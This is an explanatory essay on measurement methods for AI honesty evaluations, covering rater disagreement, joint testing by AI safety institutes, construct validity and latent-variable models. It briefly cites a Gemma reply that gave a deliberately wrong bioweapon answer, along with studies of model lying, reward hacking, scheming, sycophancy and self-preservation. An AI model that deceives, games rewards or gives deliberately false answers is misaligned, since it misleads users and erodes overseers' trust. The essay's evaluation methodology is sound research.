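The three results in the table disagreed even though they all refer to the width halfway up, which had already narrowed this ambiguity. X-ray scattering averages over a larger area than the microscopes do, so it may have measured a slightly different quantity. Each method also relies on a physical model of how electrons or X-rays interact with the line, and one or more of those models may be wrong. Dixson and colleagues stress that a comparison can show the size of the dark uncertainty without showing its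 source.

People also cannot rule out dark uncertainty just because a few results pass a consistency test. When Dixson and colleagues increased the variance of each result by (0.25 nm)², a quarter of the estimated dark variance, a standard test no longer detected the inconsistency.

### The unexplained gap between tests A and B

The same subtraction works for the two tests of lying. Their average score is 0.265, and each score is 0.145 away from it, which gives a variance between the tests of 0.042. The two budgets gave variances of 0.0040 and 0.0037, so random variation should contribute about 0.004. Subtracting that leaves 0.038, an unexplained standard deviation of about 0.20, which is three times the standard uncertainty in test B's budget.

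Two tests are far too few to estimate the unexplained standard deviation well. If scores from different tests follow a normal distribution, its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to more than 6, even though rates between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. We can therefore infer very little from the two scores about how much a third team's score would differ.

The model's consensus value of 26.5% also needs careful interpretation. If test A counts only false statements and test B counts every kind of deception, 26.5% is not the rate of either. Averaging the top and bottom widths of a line with straight sides gives the width halfway up, but the consensus value doesn't correspond to a halfway definition of lying that anyone asked about.

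Adding the 0.20 to the budget makes the stated uncertainty more realistic, but the teams still have to find out whether the 0.20 comes from a hidden error, different conditions or different definitions.

### When several institutes test the same model

Metrologists look for such causes with interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same object independently. The closest equivalent in AI is joint testing by national AI safety institutes. In a 2024 trial, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model that all three could run. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports the results for two benchmarks:

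| Institute | GSM8K: school mathematics, % correct | SQuAD2.0: reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The initial scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points on GSM8K and 4.7 points on SQuAD2.0. Both are many times larger than the stated uncertainties, so a random-effects model would give a large dark uncertainty for each benchmark, although the causes were quite different.

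For GSM8K, the institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together, and found that their software differed in how it extracted the model's answers and how much reasoning it allowed. Once they aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points and the standard deviation fell to 0.9. The original spread was mostly due to a hidden error, which the institutes could remove once they found it.

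For SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. The British and Singaporean teams gave basic instructions. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent more time improving its prompt for this benchmark. None of them needed to correct a score, because a model's performance with basic instructions and its performance after careful prompting are both reasonable things to measure. The institutes discussed reporting a distribution of scores across prompting strategies, much as Bich would describe the pin by several diameters.

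The network's third exercise, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested how AI agents handle fraud and sensitive information in nine languages. It was less like an interlaboratory comparison because Singapore ran the main tests, while the other participants largely translated the tasks and annotated the results. This arrangement is useful for comparing languages and judges, but it can't show how much the results depend on who built the test.

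For *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), institutes from Singapore and South Korea agreed on 12 office and customer-service scenarios, three AI models, the scoring criteria and the judge. Each institute then built its own software and ran every scenario ten times with each model. On the six scenarios Singapore designed, one model completed the task both correctly and safely in 58.3% of Singapore's runs but only 35.0% of South Korea's.

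That gap is about 2.6 standard errors by the usual formula. But it is the largest gap in six such comparisons, and the other five were all below five points, so chance could still explain part of it. The gap came from how often the model completed the task correctly. The two institutes' safety results were nearly the same, with perfect safety scores in 100% and 98.3% of runs.

The institutes' software differed in several ways that might explain the gap. A language model played the user in both versions. In Singapore's version it took turns with the agent, and in Korea's the agent had to call it as a tool. The limits on run length also differed. Baek and colleagues do not identify which difference caused the gap. Because both institutes used the same judge, the comparison also can't reveal errors that the judge made in both sets of runs.

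None of these exercises tested honesty or deception. If institutes can get results this far apart from the same scenarios and criteria, two teams that independently design tests for lying will probably get larger gaps.

### Changing the definition and nothing else

One of Baek and colleagues' cases shows more directly how a definition affects a score. They asked an agent to summarise reports of software problems and remove any sensitive data. The agent read only the titles, so it never saw the sensitive data and did not leak any. The judge marked this as safe, but a human annotator thought it should be "not applicable" because the agent had never faced the risk. The two labels reflect the same account of what the agent did but different definitions of "safe", which can mean that nothing leaked or that the agent handled a real risk well.

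Evaluators can measure this effect by having the same judge score the same transcripts under several definitions. Suppose the teams behind tests A and B each score their transcripts under a narrow definition of lying, which covers only false statements, and a broad one, which also covers omissions and misleading framing. Test A's transcripts score 12% under the narrow definition and 39% under the broad one, and test B's score 14% and 41%. Changing the definition moves both scores by 27 points, while the tests differ by two points under either definition. The original gap therefore came almost entirely from the teams' choice of definition.

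The results could also be 12% and 15% for test A, and 38% and 41% for test B. In that case the definition accounts for only three points. The other 26 must come from something else, such as more pressure in test B's scenarios or an error in how one of the teams ran its test.

This design treats the definition as another facet of the test, which the team can cross with the phrasing and the judge. Someone measuring the metal pin can switch from the widest diameter to the average without altering the micrometer. But the definition is part of the judge model's prompt, so changing the definition also changes the phrasing. The team should therefore word each definition in several ways. If three versions of the narrow definition give 11%, 12% and 13%, and three versions of the broad one give 38%, 39% and 40%, the difference between the two definitions comes from their meaning rather than their wording.

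More specific definitions also leave judges less to interpret. Baek and colleagues preferred criteria such as "No API keys were disclosed in any email" to a general ban on disclosing sensitive information. When humans checked a sample of the verdicts, they agreed with the judge on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. But an agent that emails someone's medical records would pass the API key criterion, so a team needs many such criteria to cover what people mean by leaking sensitive information.

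Rescoring can only use what is already in the transcripts. If test A's scenarios all required a yes-or-no answer, the model had little opportunity to mislead by omission, and a broader definition would hardly change the model's score. To measure how often the model deceives by omission, the team would have to write new scenarios, which would change the instrument as well as the definition.

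## When raters disagree, has someone made a mistake?

Two people can read the same transcript, apply the same definition of lying and still give different verdicts. Evaluators usually deal with this by having several people rate each transcript and merging the ratings into one "gold" label, most often by majority vote. They then treat the gold labels as correct when they check a judge model.

This assumes that each transcript has one correct label, so anyone who chose another label made a mistake. More elaborate ways of merging ratings can rest on the same assumption. The statistical model in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) gives each item one true category and a difficulty, and each annotator an accuracy and a bias. A split vote then means that the annotators were inaccurate or biased, or that the item was difficult, because the model cannot represent an item with two acceptable labels.

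Adding more raters can hide their disagreement by making the merged label more stable. *BRIGHTER* (2025), a collection of texts labelled for emotion in 28 languages, distinguishes agreement between annotators from the reliability of the merged labels, which tends to rise with the number of annotators. Suppose each rater has a 40% chance of calling a certain transcript deceptive. A panel of five would label it deceptive by majority vote about 32% of the time, so a second panel could easily reverse the first one's label. A panel of 101 would label it deceptive only about 2% of the time, but any two raters would still agree only 52% of the time, however large the panel.

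### From a rater's view to a rater's answer

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that each item has a single correct label. In its model, each rater has a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable for an item. If the options for a transcript are "deceptive" and "not deceptive", the set can contain either label or both. In the paper, rating indeterminacy means that a rater considers more than one rating reasonable. This is broader than indeterminacy in the concept itself, since a rater may accept both labels only because part of the conversation is missing.

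Most rating tasks use forced choice, where raters have to pick exactly one option. Guerdan and colleagues connect the raters' views to their picks with a formula:

O = F(Eθ*)

The vector θ* gives the share of raters with each stable response set, meaning the labels a rater would report without any slips. The error matrix E holds the probabilities of reporting each set, given the stable one. For example, a rater whose stable set contains only "deceptive" might skip a sentence and report only "not deceptive". Multiplying θ* by E gives the share of raters who report each set. The forced-choice matrix F then holds the probabilities of picking each option, given the reported set. Raters with one label in their set pick that label, and raters with both have to choose one. The result, O, is the share of raters who pick each option, which is usually all that evaluators see.

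Suppose there are no rating errors, so E changes nothing. Of the human raters, 30% find only "deceptive" reasonable, 20% find only "not deceptive" reasonable, and 50% accept both. A judge model's repeated runs split the same way. The humans who accept both labels pick "deceptive" 20% of the time, while the judge picks it in 80% of its runs in that group.

| Response set | Share | Humans who pick "deceptive" | Judge's runs that pick "deceptive" |
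|---|---|---|---|
| Only "deceptive" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Only "not deceptive" | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 40% | 70% |

The underlying views are identical, but the rates differ by 30 points. Most humans pick "not deceptive" and most of the judge's runs pick "deceptive", so a standard check would count the judge as wrong. Response sets would have shown a perfect match, since 80% of both humans and runs accept "deceptive" and 70% of both accept "not deceptive". Some of the variance between judges in test B's uncertainty budget could have the same cause.

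Slips may have a much smaller effect on the overall rate. If a tenth of the humans who accept only one label report the other by mistake, the humans' rate falls from 40% to 39%, because slips in opposite directions mostly cancel.

Evaluators can't infer the response sets from the picks. A rate of 40% would also result if 40% of raters accepted only "deceptive" and 60% accepted only "not deceptive". Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, meaning that raters have a distinct option for every possible set. Here, adding a third option, "both are reasonable", would be enough. Even then, evaluators would learn only the reported sets, Eθ*, which include any slips.

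The formula also relies on two independence assumptions. Raters with the same stable response set must have the same chance of slipping, and raters who report the same set must have the same chance of picking a given option. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that real raters may be less uniform than this.

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) adjust labels to account for raters who are consistently severe or who keep to the middle of the scale. They use a many-facet Rasch model, which estimates each rater's severity along with the quality of each item. Correcting for severity makes sense if severity is an error, but a severe rater may only be judging more strictly than other people do in cases the concept leaves open.

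It can be hard to tell whether a rater has made a mistake or the concept is indeterminate. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) describes several rounds of labelling texts for stigma. Three experienced annotators had an exact agreement of .62 in one round. In the next round, a new annotator worked with two of them, and agreement fell to .39. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the texts, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two.

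The new annotator could have misapplied the guidelines (an error in E), labelled every doubtful text as stigma (a different F), or held a different view of what stigma is (a different θ*). The labels fit all three explanations. The annotators discussed their disagreements and the team revised the guidelines, which suggests that the old ones had left at least some cases open.

### Choosing a judge of toxicity

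Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks to find out how much forced choice distorts the selection of a judge model. One task used Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. The researchers sampled each judge ten times per item to estimate its forced choices and its response sets.

The human ratings were all forced choices, so the researchers had to reconstruct the humans' response sets. They used a parameter β, the probability that a rater who picked the negative option, such as "not toxic", would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, 60 of every 100 humans picked "not deceptive", and 40 of those 60 accepted both labels, so β is two thirds. For the judge it is 10/30, or one third. Real judges' estimated values of β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 when they rated the fluency of summaries. Guerdan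 and colleagues tried values for the humans across the range they had found in the judges.

They then asked how often each judge would agree with the humans about which items to suppress. The person who runs the filter chooses a threshold τ, and the filter suppresses a comment if at least that share of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. A cautious moderator could set τ at 0.2 to catch anything that a fifth of raters might reasonably call toxic. Standard validation instead selects the judge whose forced choices best match the humans'.

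In the worst case across the experiments, standard validation selected a judge that performed 31% worse than the one selected with response sets. In an example from the guide to the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the best judge, o3-Mini, came fourth under the standard method. An earlier version of the study, with eight judges, gave a more extreme example for toxicity. Mistral Small was the best judge but came seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with the humans' than Mistral Small's.

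The researchers had no real response sets from humans, so these results show how badly standard validation can go wrong if people resolve doubtful cases in the assumed ways, but not whether people do resolve them that way. In the earlier version, some forced-choice measures did nearly as well as response sets for low values of β, provided they compared the full split of human picks with the judge's split instead of using one gold label.

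A team with existing forced-choice data does not have to start again, because Guerdan and colleagues found that about 100 items rated in both formats were enough to reconstruct the response sets fairly well. But the reconstruction depends on the independence assumptions. A team that applied the humans' β of two thirds to the judge in the worked example would conclude that 90% of the judge's runs accept "deceptive", when the correct figure is 80%.

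### Asking the same raters again

Evaluators can look for slips by having people rate the same items again once they have had time to forget their first answers. Forced choice makes the results hard to interpret, because someone who accepts both labels may pick a different one the second time. If each pick in the worked example is independent, an undecided human has a 32% chance of changing their answer (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). About 16% of all human ratings would then change without anyone making a slip. If raters report response sets instead, these changes disappear, leaving only slips and changes of mind.

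*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how consistently annotators rated the similarity of paired language-model responses on a five-point scale. For each of three kinds of similarity, annotators repeated 24 judgments after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 to 19 of the 24 cases and never changed a rating by more than one point. Ratings from two different annotators differed by more than one point in 16% to 22% of comparisons.

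If annotators differed from their own earlier ratings as much as they differ from one another, the chance of seeing no such gap in 24 repeat ratings of overall similarity would be about 0.3%. Most of the larger disagreements therefore seem to come from stable differences between annotators. This doesn't mean that both annotators are right, since someone can misread a scoring guide the same way twice.

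In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. The annotators' second ratings correlated with each other at 0.678, more strongly than either annotator's second ratings correlated with their own first ones. They changed their ratings most on the texts where they had initially disagreed most.

This suggests that much of the original disagreement was error. But the 250 texts included some with very large initial disagreements, and ratings that are unusually far apart tend to be closer on a second attempt purely by chance. The annotators may also have come to interpret "subjective" the same way.

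Neither study involved deception, so we don't know which pattern would hold for labels of lying. The same design would work for judge models. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Rating Roulette* that these models also give inconsistent scores when asked to score the same item again.

### Tightening the scoring rule

A team can also make its scoring rule more specific and see whether disagreement falls. For example, Gemma gave a wrong answer about a bioweapon and immediately admitted that it was deliberate. Raters would probably agree about this case if the team specified that a falsehood is not deceptive when the model admits it in the same reply. But that wouldn't mean half of them had been wrong before, because the old rule didn't cover such cases.

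Making the change in two steps is more informative. The team would first retrain the raters on the existing rule and give them more time, then add the new rule. If disagreement falls after the retraining, a lot of it was probably error. If it falls only after the new rule is added, the old rule had probably left those cases open. For properties such as helpfulness, Guerdan and colleagues expect some indeterminacy to remain after both steps, because context and tighter definitions reduce it but seldom remove it completely.

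Agreement can also rise for bad reasons. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of people labelling videos with AI assistance, cautions that higher consistency may reflect useful coordination or a collapse of disagreement. Linacre, in *Judge Ratings with Forced Agreement*, argues that raters under pressure to agree start to act as one judge. Each rating then adds less independent information, so the measurement becomes less valid even as the agreement statistics improve. If a trainer tells everyone how to label Gemma's answer, the raters may just be learning the trainer's opinion, so the retraining should use only examples that the written rule already settles.

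### Do raters lack information or effort?

Raters may accept both labels for reasons unrelated to the concept of deception. A rater in a hurry may answer "both are reasonable" because it is convenient, and a careful rater may do so because the transcript leaves out the model's instructions or the results of its tool calls.

Evaluators can check for lack of effort by mixing in transcripts with an obvious answer. If a rater accepts both labels for an agent that fails to download a file and says so, the rater is probably not paying attention. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* used this kind of check, with pairs of identical responses.

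Careless response sets do less damage when a team only wants to rank judge models. Guerdan and colleagues found that the rankings stayed stable, because every judge was compared with the same faulty human ratings. Careless response sets are a bigger problem when a team wants to count borderline transcripts, since each careless "both" adds to the count.

To test for missing information, the team could give half the raters a fuller record, including the model's written reasoning and everything its tools returned. If 50% of raters accept both labels with the ordinary transcript but only 10% do with the fuller record, most of the apparent indeterminacy came from missing facts. If the figure stays near 50%, it becomes more plausible that the concept is indeterminate, although one could still argue that some further fact would settle the case.

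Raters could also have a separate option for "not enough information", but they may not all use it the same way. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that fix software by operating its visual interface, two reviewers annotated 32 records of the agents' work. They agreed in 87.5% of cases about whether an agent had checked the interface again after its final edit. They agreed less about whether it had gone through stages such as interpreting and diagnosing the problem, and many of those disagreements were about whether to write "not observed" or "unknown".

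Raters of deception would face a similar choice between "the model had no plan to mislead" and "the transcript doesn't show whether it had one". *CUA-SWE* treats its stage labels as exploratory, and reports how many were "unknown" and how much the reviewers agreed before they resolved their differences.

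## Do different tests of one property agree once noise is removed?

Tests A and B differed by 29 points on a single model. This gap matters less to people who only want to rank models by how much they lie. Suppose both teams test 20 models, and test B's score is 29 points higher every time. The two tests then rank the models identically, and their scores have a perfect correlation of 1. If the correlation were near 0, a model's score on one test would barely help predict its score on the other, and it would be doubtful that both tests measure lying.

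### How a construct gets its meaning

Psychologists can't check an anxiety score against a correct value, and evaluators have the same problem with honesty. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) proposed checking whether the scores relate to other things as a theory predicts. In their account, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things.

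Their example is a test that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test may measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. It also correlates .45 with ratings of tenseness by the students' fraternity brothers and .68 with an existing anxiety scale, as one would expect if it measures anxiety. It has almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against ambition.

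A network for lying could start with a few predictions. A model's score on a test of lying should rise if its developer trains it to mislead people, and should not depend much on the length of its answers. Two tests of lying should also correlate. Cronbach and Meehl point out that if they don't, either test could be wrong, or the researchers could have formulated the construct badly, and the correlation alone cannot show which.

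Predictions are most useful when researchers make them precise and write them down in advance. Austin et al. (2025) describe how Reynolds and colleagues did this for a questionnaire about truthful communication. They predicted that its scores would correlate .58 with an honesty scale, .10 with a scale for openness to experience and −.48 with a scale for "pervasive bullshitting". The correlations among 525 participants were .61, .00 and −.45. These results strongly support the questionnaire, although participants filled in all the scales themselves, so some of the agreement could come from a habit of flattering themselves.

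Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that even in psychology, few researchers use these networks to quantify construct validity, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Salaudeen and colleagues consider an explicit network for AI constructs vital and call it "a missing piece".

### Correcting a correlation for noise

Random error lowers correlations. If test A would rank the models quite differently on a second run, its ranking can't match test B's closely, even if both tests measure the same thing. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without random error:

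r(corrected) = r(AB) / √(r(AA) × r(BB))

Here r(AB) is the observed correlation, and r(AA) and r(BB) are the two tests' reliabilities, based on the variation between models' scores. Independent errors spread out each test's scores without making the two sets rise and fall together. The observed correlation is therefore the error-free correlation multiplied by the square root of each reliability, and the formula reverses this by dividing by both square roots.

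Suppose two tests have an observed correlation of 0.45 across 20 models. If their reliabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, the square root of the product is 0.47, and the corrected correlation is 0.95. Noise could then explain nearly all of the disagreement. If the reliabilities are 0.80 and 0.70, the square root is 0.75, and the corrected correlation is only 0.60. Some of the disagreement must then have a source other than noise.

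But 20 models are too few to be confident about this. The 95% interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.01 to 0.74. After correction with the higher reliabilities, it runs from 0.01 to 0.99, so the tests might still rank the models almost the same way. With 100 models, the corrected interval would be 0.37 to 0.79, which would rule that out if the reliabilities are accurate.

These intervals also assume that the models are independent, but models from the same developer often share training data and methods. If the 20 models belong to eight families whose members behave almost identically, the teams have little more evidence than eight models would provide. The interval for the observed correlation would then be roughly −0.37 to 0.88.

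The result also depends on how the teams estimate reliability. Kishore's simulated ratings had a reliability of 0.93 when estimated from reruns alone, but 0.74 overall. If both tests of lying had a reliability of 0.93, the correction would raise their correlation from 0.45 to 0.48, but if both had a reliability of 0.74, it would raise it to 0.61. A team that only reruns its test will therefore underestimate how much of the disagreement is noise.

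Errors that the two tests share cause the opposite problem. If both teams use a judge that marks down the writing style of certain models, those models will get worse scores on both tests. The observed correlation is then too high, and the correction increases it further. The corrected value can exceed 1, which is impossible for a real correlation.

### Same trait or same method?

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method, even if they measure different traits. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method, either of which can affect the scores. Convergent evidence is agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lack of strong agreement between tests that should measure different traits. To look for both, researchers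 measure at least two traits by at least two methods and put all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

One of Campbell and Fiske's examples comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren, which measured honesty and other traits through classmates' ratings and a word-association test. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated .74 with their ratings of courtesy, but only .12 with honesty on the word-association test. The test had a reliability of .38, compared with .80 for the ratings, but correcting for unreliability in both only raises the .12 to about .22. Classmates probably gave high ratings for everything to children they thought well of, which psychologists call a halo effect.

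The same could happen with language models. Suppose evaluators measure honesty, meaning that a model says what it believes, and deception, which also includes misleading people by omission. They measure each with a questionnaire about how the model would behave and an agent task that gives the model tools and a chance to mislead someone. They reverse the deception scores so that a high score always means good behaviour. The table gives invented correlations across many models, with reliabilities in brackets.

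| | Honesty, questionnaire | Non-deception, questionnaire | Honesty, agent task | Non-deception, agent task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
| Non-deception, questionnaire | 0.72 | (0.80) | | |
| Honesty, agent task | 0.15 | 0.12 | (0.75) | |
| Non-deception, agent task | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.65 | (0.70) |

The two measures of honesty correlate at only 0.15, and the two measures of non-deception at 0.18. The two questionnaires correlate at 0.72 and the two agent tasks at 0.65. Noise does not explain this pattern, because correcting for it raises the two lower correlations to 0.19 and 0.24 and the two higher ones to 0.87 and 0.90.

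A correlation of 0.72 between honesty and non-deception would not be suspicious by itself, since honest models probably deceive less. But if the traits were that closely related, they would also correlate strongly when measured by different methods, and those correlations are only 0.12 and 0.10. The questionnaires therefore seem to agree mostly because they use the same method. Some models may, for example, describe themselves favourably whatever the question is. If the tests mainly measured the two traits, different measures of the same trait would correlate more strongly, perhaps at 0.60, with correlations of perhaps 0.30 elsewhere.

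Campbell and Fiske found that method usually mattered more than trait in the studies they collected. They add that the distinction between the two depends on what the researcher wants to know. Someone who studies how models describe themselves would treat the agreement between the questionnaires as a finding.

### Correlations between real AI tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied these ideas to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, and excluded eight that barely separated the models or depended too much on how the models formatted their answers. For each pair of remaining benchmarks, they calculated a Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. To account for related models, they estimated uncertainty by resampling whole model families.

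Benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, generally agreed with each other, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. Correlations were frequently near or below zero within the groups for refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content, and bias. The comparison didn't include honesty or deception, so we can't tell whether tests of those would agree more.

Shared methods seemed to explain some of the agreement. Bias benchmarks that shared a design but measured different biases (gender and racial) correlated more strongly than those that measured the same bias with different designs. Desai and colleagues also fitted a regression to the correlations between benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. The coefficient for sharing a scoring format was .275, compared with .138 for sharing a concept. When they grouped scoring formats into just two categories,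 with and without a judge model, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for concept fell to about zero.

That last comparison is hard to interpret because the benchmarks' format mostly varied with the concept they tested. All but one of the refusal benchmarks used a judge, and none of the reasoning benchmarks did. The exception, a multiple-choice test of refusal, grouped with other multiple-choice tests, but it is only one benchmark.

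The study also gives an example of poor discriminant evidence. In BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, a model might be told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, for example, and then be asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). A test of lying could have the same fault if weaker models misread its scenarios and make false statements by mistake.

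Two other studies disagree sharply on whether models that behave well in one respect also behave well in others. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora et al., 2026) compared evaluations of reward hacking, scheming, factuality, sycophancy and other behaviour across OpenAI's models from o3 to GPT-5.5. The average Spearman correlation was only .107, although this was higher than chance would produce. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 37 kinds of behaviour and found that models that did well on one usually did well on others, with self-preservation the main exception.

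The choice of models could explain part of the difference. Petrova and Burden tested models from nine providers, and the models' average scores ranged from 2.92 to 4.66 on a five-point scale. Models from one developer may be more alike. When the real differences between models are small, random error makes up more of the variation in scores, which lowers correlations even if the tests are equally precise.

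Method could also matter, because Jagadeesh and colleagues combined public and internal evaluations from many sources, while Petrova and Burden scored all their scenarios with the same primary judge, Claude Opus 4.5. The judge's scores correlated .84 with people's average scores on 50 scenarios, but the judge and the people seldom agreed about which faults a transcript contained (.11 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). If the judge, like the schoolchildren's classmates, has a general impression of each model that affects all of that model's scores, different kinds of behaviour would seem more closely related than they are.

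### What models say and what they do

Studies that compare questionnaires with behaviour come closest to the invented table. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) found that models give stable answers about their personality traits, but these answers do not consistently predict their behaviour. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared 25 models on four traits and found that their self-descriptions often failed to predict how they ranked in practice.

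Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, investigated why. They suspected that general personality questionnaires were too vague, so they also asked 11 models about their attitudes and intentions towards a specific task. They ran each model under about 54 combinations of settings and instructions, and correlated its answers with its behaviour across those conditions. This shows whether a model's answers and behaviour change together, but not whether the models that claim to be most honest behave most honestly.

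When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers correlated with behaviour at .67 for honesty, which here meant well-calibrated confidence rather than not lying. For sycophancy, a tendency to go along with other people's opinions, the correlation was .47. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation fell to .53 for honesty and −.07 for sycophancy.

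The study also measured how consistent the answers and the behaviour were between the two arrangements. For honesty, the correlation was .81 for answers and .45 for behaviour. If we treat these as reliabilities, the correction raises .53 to about .88, so the questionnaire and the task may largely reflect the same thing. The calculation is rough because all the figures are averages over models. The same correction raises the same-conversation figure of .67 to 1.11, which is impossible for a correlation. This suggests that sharing a conversation pushed answers and behaviour in the same direction.

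For sycophancy, the answers were fairly consistent (.59), but the behaviour's reliability was effectively zero (−.02), so the correction can't be used. Kocielnik and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to context. When the questions were still in the conversation, the models' sycophantic behaviour tended to follow them. The models may have behaved quite predictably within each arrangement, so it would be misleading to call all of that variation noise.

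### What to check before blaming the concept

If tests of one property still correlate weakly after correction for noise, researchers have reason to check the definitions, the conditions and the tests before concluding that the concept is indeterminate.

Wallach and colleagues (2025), whose work Salaudeen and colleagues describe, distinguish a background concept, the range of meanings people attach to a word, from a systematized concept, the explicit definition a team adopts and then turns into something it can measure. "Honesty" is a background concept. "Never asserting what one believes to be false" and "never trying to create a false belief" are two systematized versions of it. If the two teams chose different versions, their tests may correlate poorly because "honesty" is ambiguous, even if each test measures exactly what its team intended. The teams could check for this by scoring both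 sets of transcripts under each definition.

Tests of deception can also disagree because their conditions differ. Xu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that deception can depend on context. Suppose one model lies more often than another when nothing is at stake, but less often when lying brings a reward. A test with rewards and a test without them would rank these models in opposite orders, even if both tests were perfectly reliable. Matching the conditions should remove the disagreement.

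A test may also be invalid, and checking further predictions from the network can reveal this. Evaluators could instruct a model to mislead people and check whether its score rises. They could also read the transcripts to see what produced the scores. Cronbach and Meehl mention a mathematics test on which students often go wrong because they misread the questions, which changes what a low score means. If a test of lying fails these checks, its poor correlation with another test is weak evidence about the concept of lying.

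How much of this work the team needs to do depends on what it wants to claim. Salaudeen and colleagues distinguish five kinds of validity. If the team claims only that the model lies in 41% of scenarios like those in test B, under a stated scoring rule, it mainly needs content validity (the scenarios cover the relevant situations) and external validity (the result holds in other settings). To predict customer complaints, it also needs criterion validity, which it could show by comparing scores with actual complaints. Only a claim that the model is dishonest depends heavily on construct validity, including convergent and discriminant evidence. The fifth kind, consequential validity, concerns the effects of using the test, such as whether using it gives developers a reason to train their models for it.

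Indeterminacy can lower a correlation too. Suppose 10% of model X's transcripts are clear lies and 40% are borderline, while 25% of model Y's are clear lies and 5% are borderline. A test that counts only clear lies gives X 10% and Y 25%, but a test that also counts borderline cases gives X 50% and Y 30%, which reverses the order. The concept of lying may not determine which model lies more. But the scores would be the same if "lying" were ambiguous and the tests measured two different, definite properties, so the correlation can't distinguish indeterminacy from ambiguity.

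A high correlation between two tests of lying does not rule out indeterminacy in the concept. If models that tell more clear lies also produce more borderline cases, the two tests will rank the models in the same order, no matter how many transcripts are borderline.

Cronbach and Meehl describe a kind of vagueness that more research could reduce. A construct's meaning is "underdetermined" when researchers know few of the laws that involve it. In their view, researchers will be able to say precisely what anxiety is, for example, only once they know all the laws that involve it. Evaluators know few laws about lying in language models, so some cases that now seem indeterminate may become clear as they learn more. They may also find that lying works better as two constructs, such as false statements and misleading omissions. Cronbach and Meehl would count this as redefining the construct and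 would require new data to test it, since a division that fits the first 20 models tested well may do so only by chance.

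## What can a latent-variable model reveal about the property behind the scores?

A correlation compares two tests at a time. Latent-variable models use the correlations among many tests, or among many scenarios within one test, to infer an unobserved quantity that could explain them all. The approach goes back to 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a single general factor behind people's results on different intelligence tests. Evaluators can use it to ask whether a single tendency to deceive could explain a set of AI models' scores.

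### Two ways to model a score

The simplest version is the one-factor model, which Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write as:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is an AI model's score on test i, and ξ is the latent variable. The loading λᵢ is how much the score rises when ξ rises by one unit, αᵢ is the expected score when ξ is zero, and εᵢ is the error.

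Suppose evaluators score many AI models on four behaviours: stating falsehoods, leaving out relevant facts, framing truths misleadingly and covering up mistakes. They rescale the scores and the latent variable ξ to each have a variance of 1. If every behaviour has a loading of 0.6, any two of them correlate at 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Among AI models with the same value of ξ, the behaviours would not correlate. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, call this the principle of local independence.

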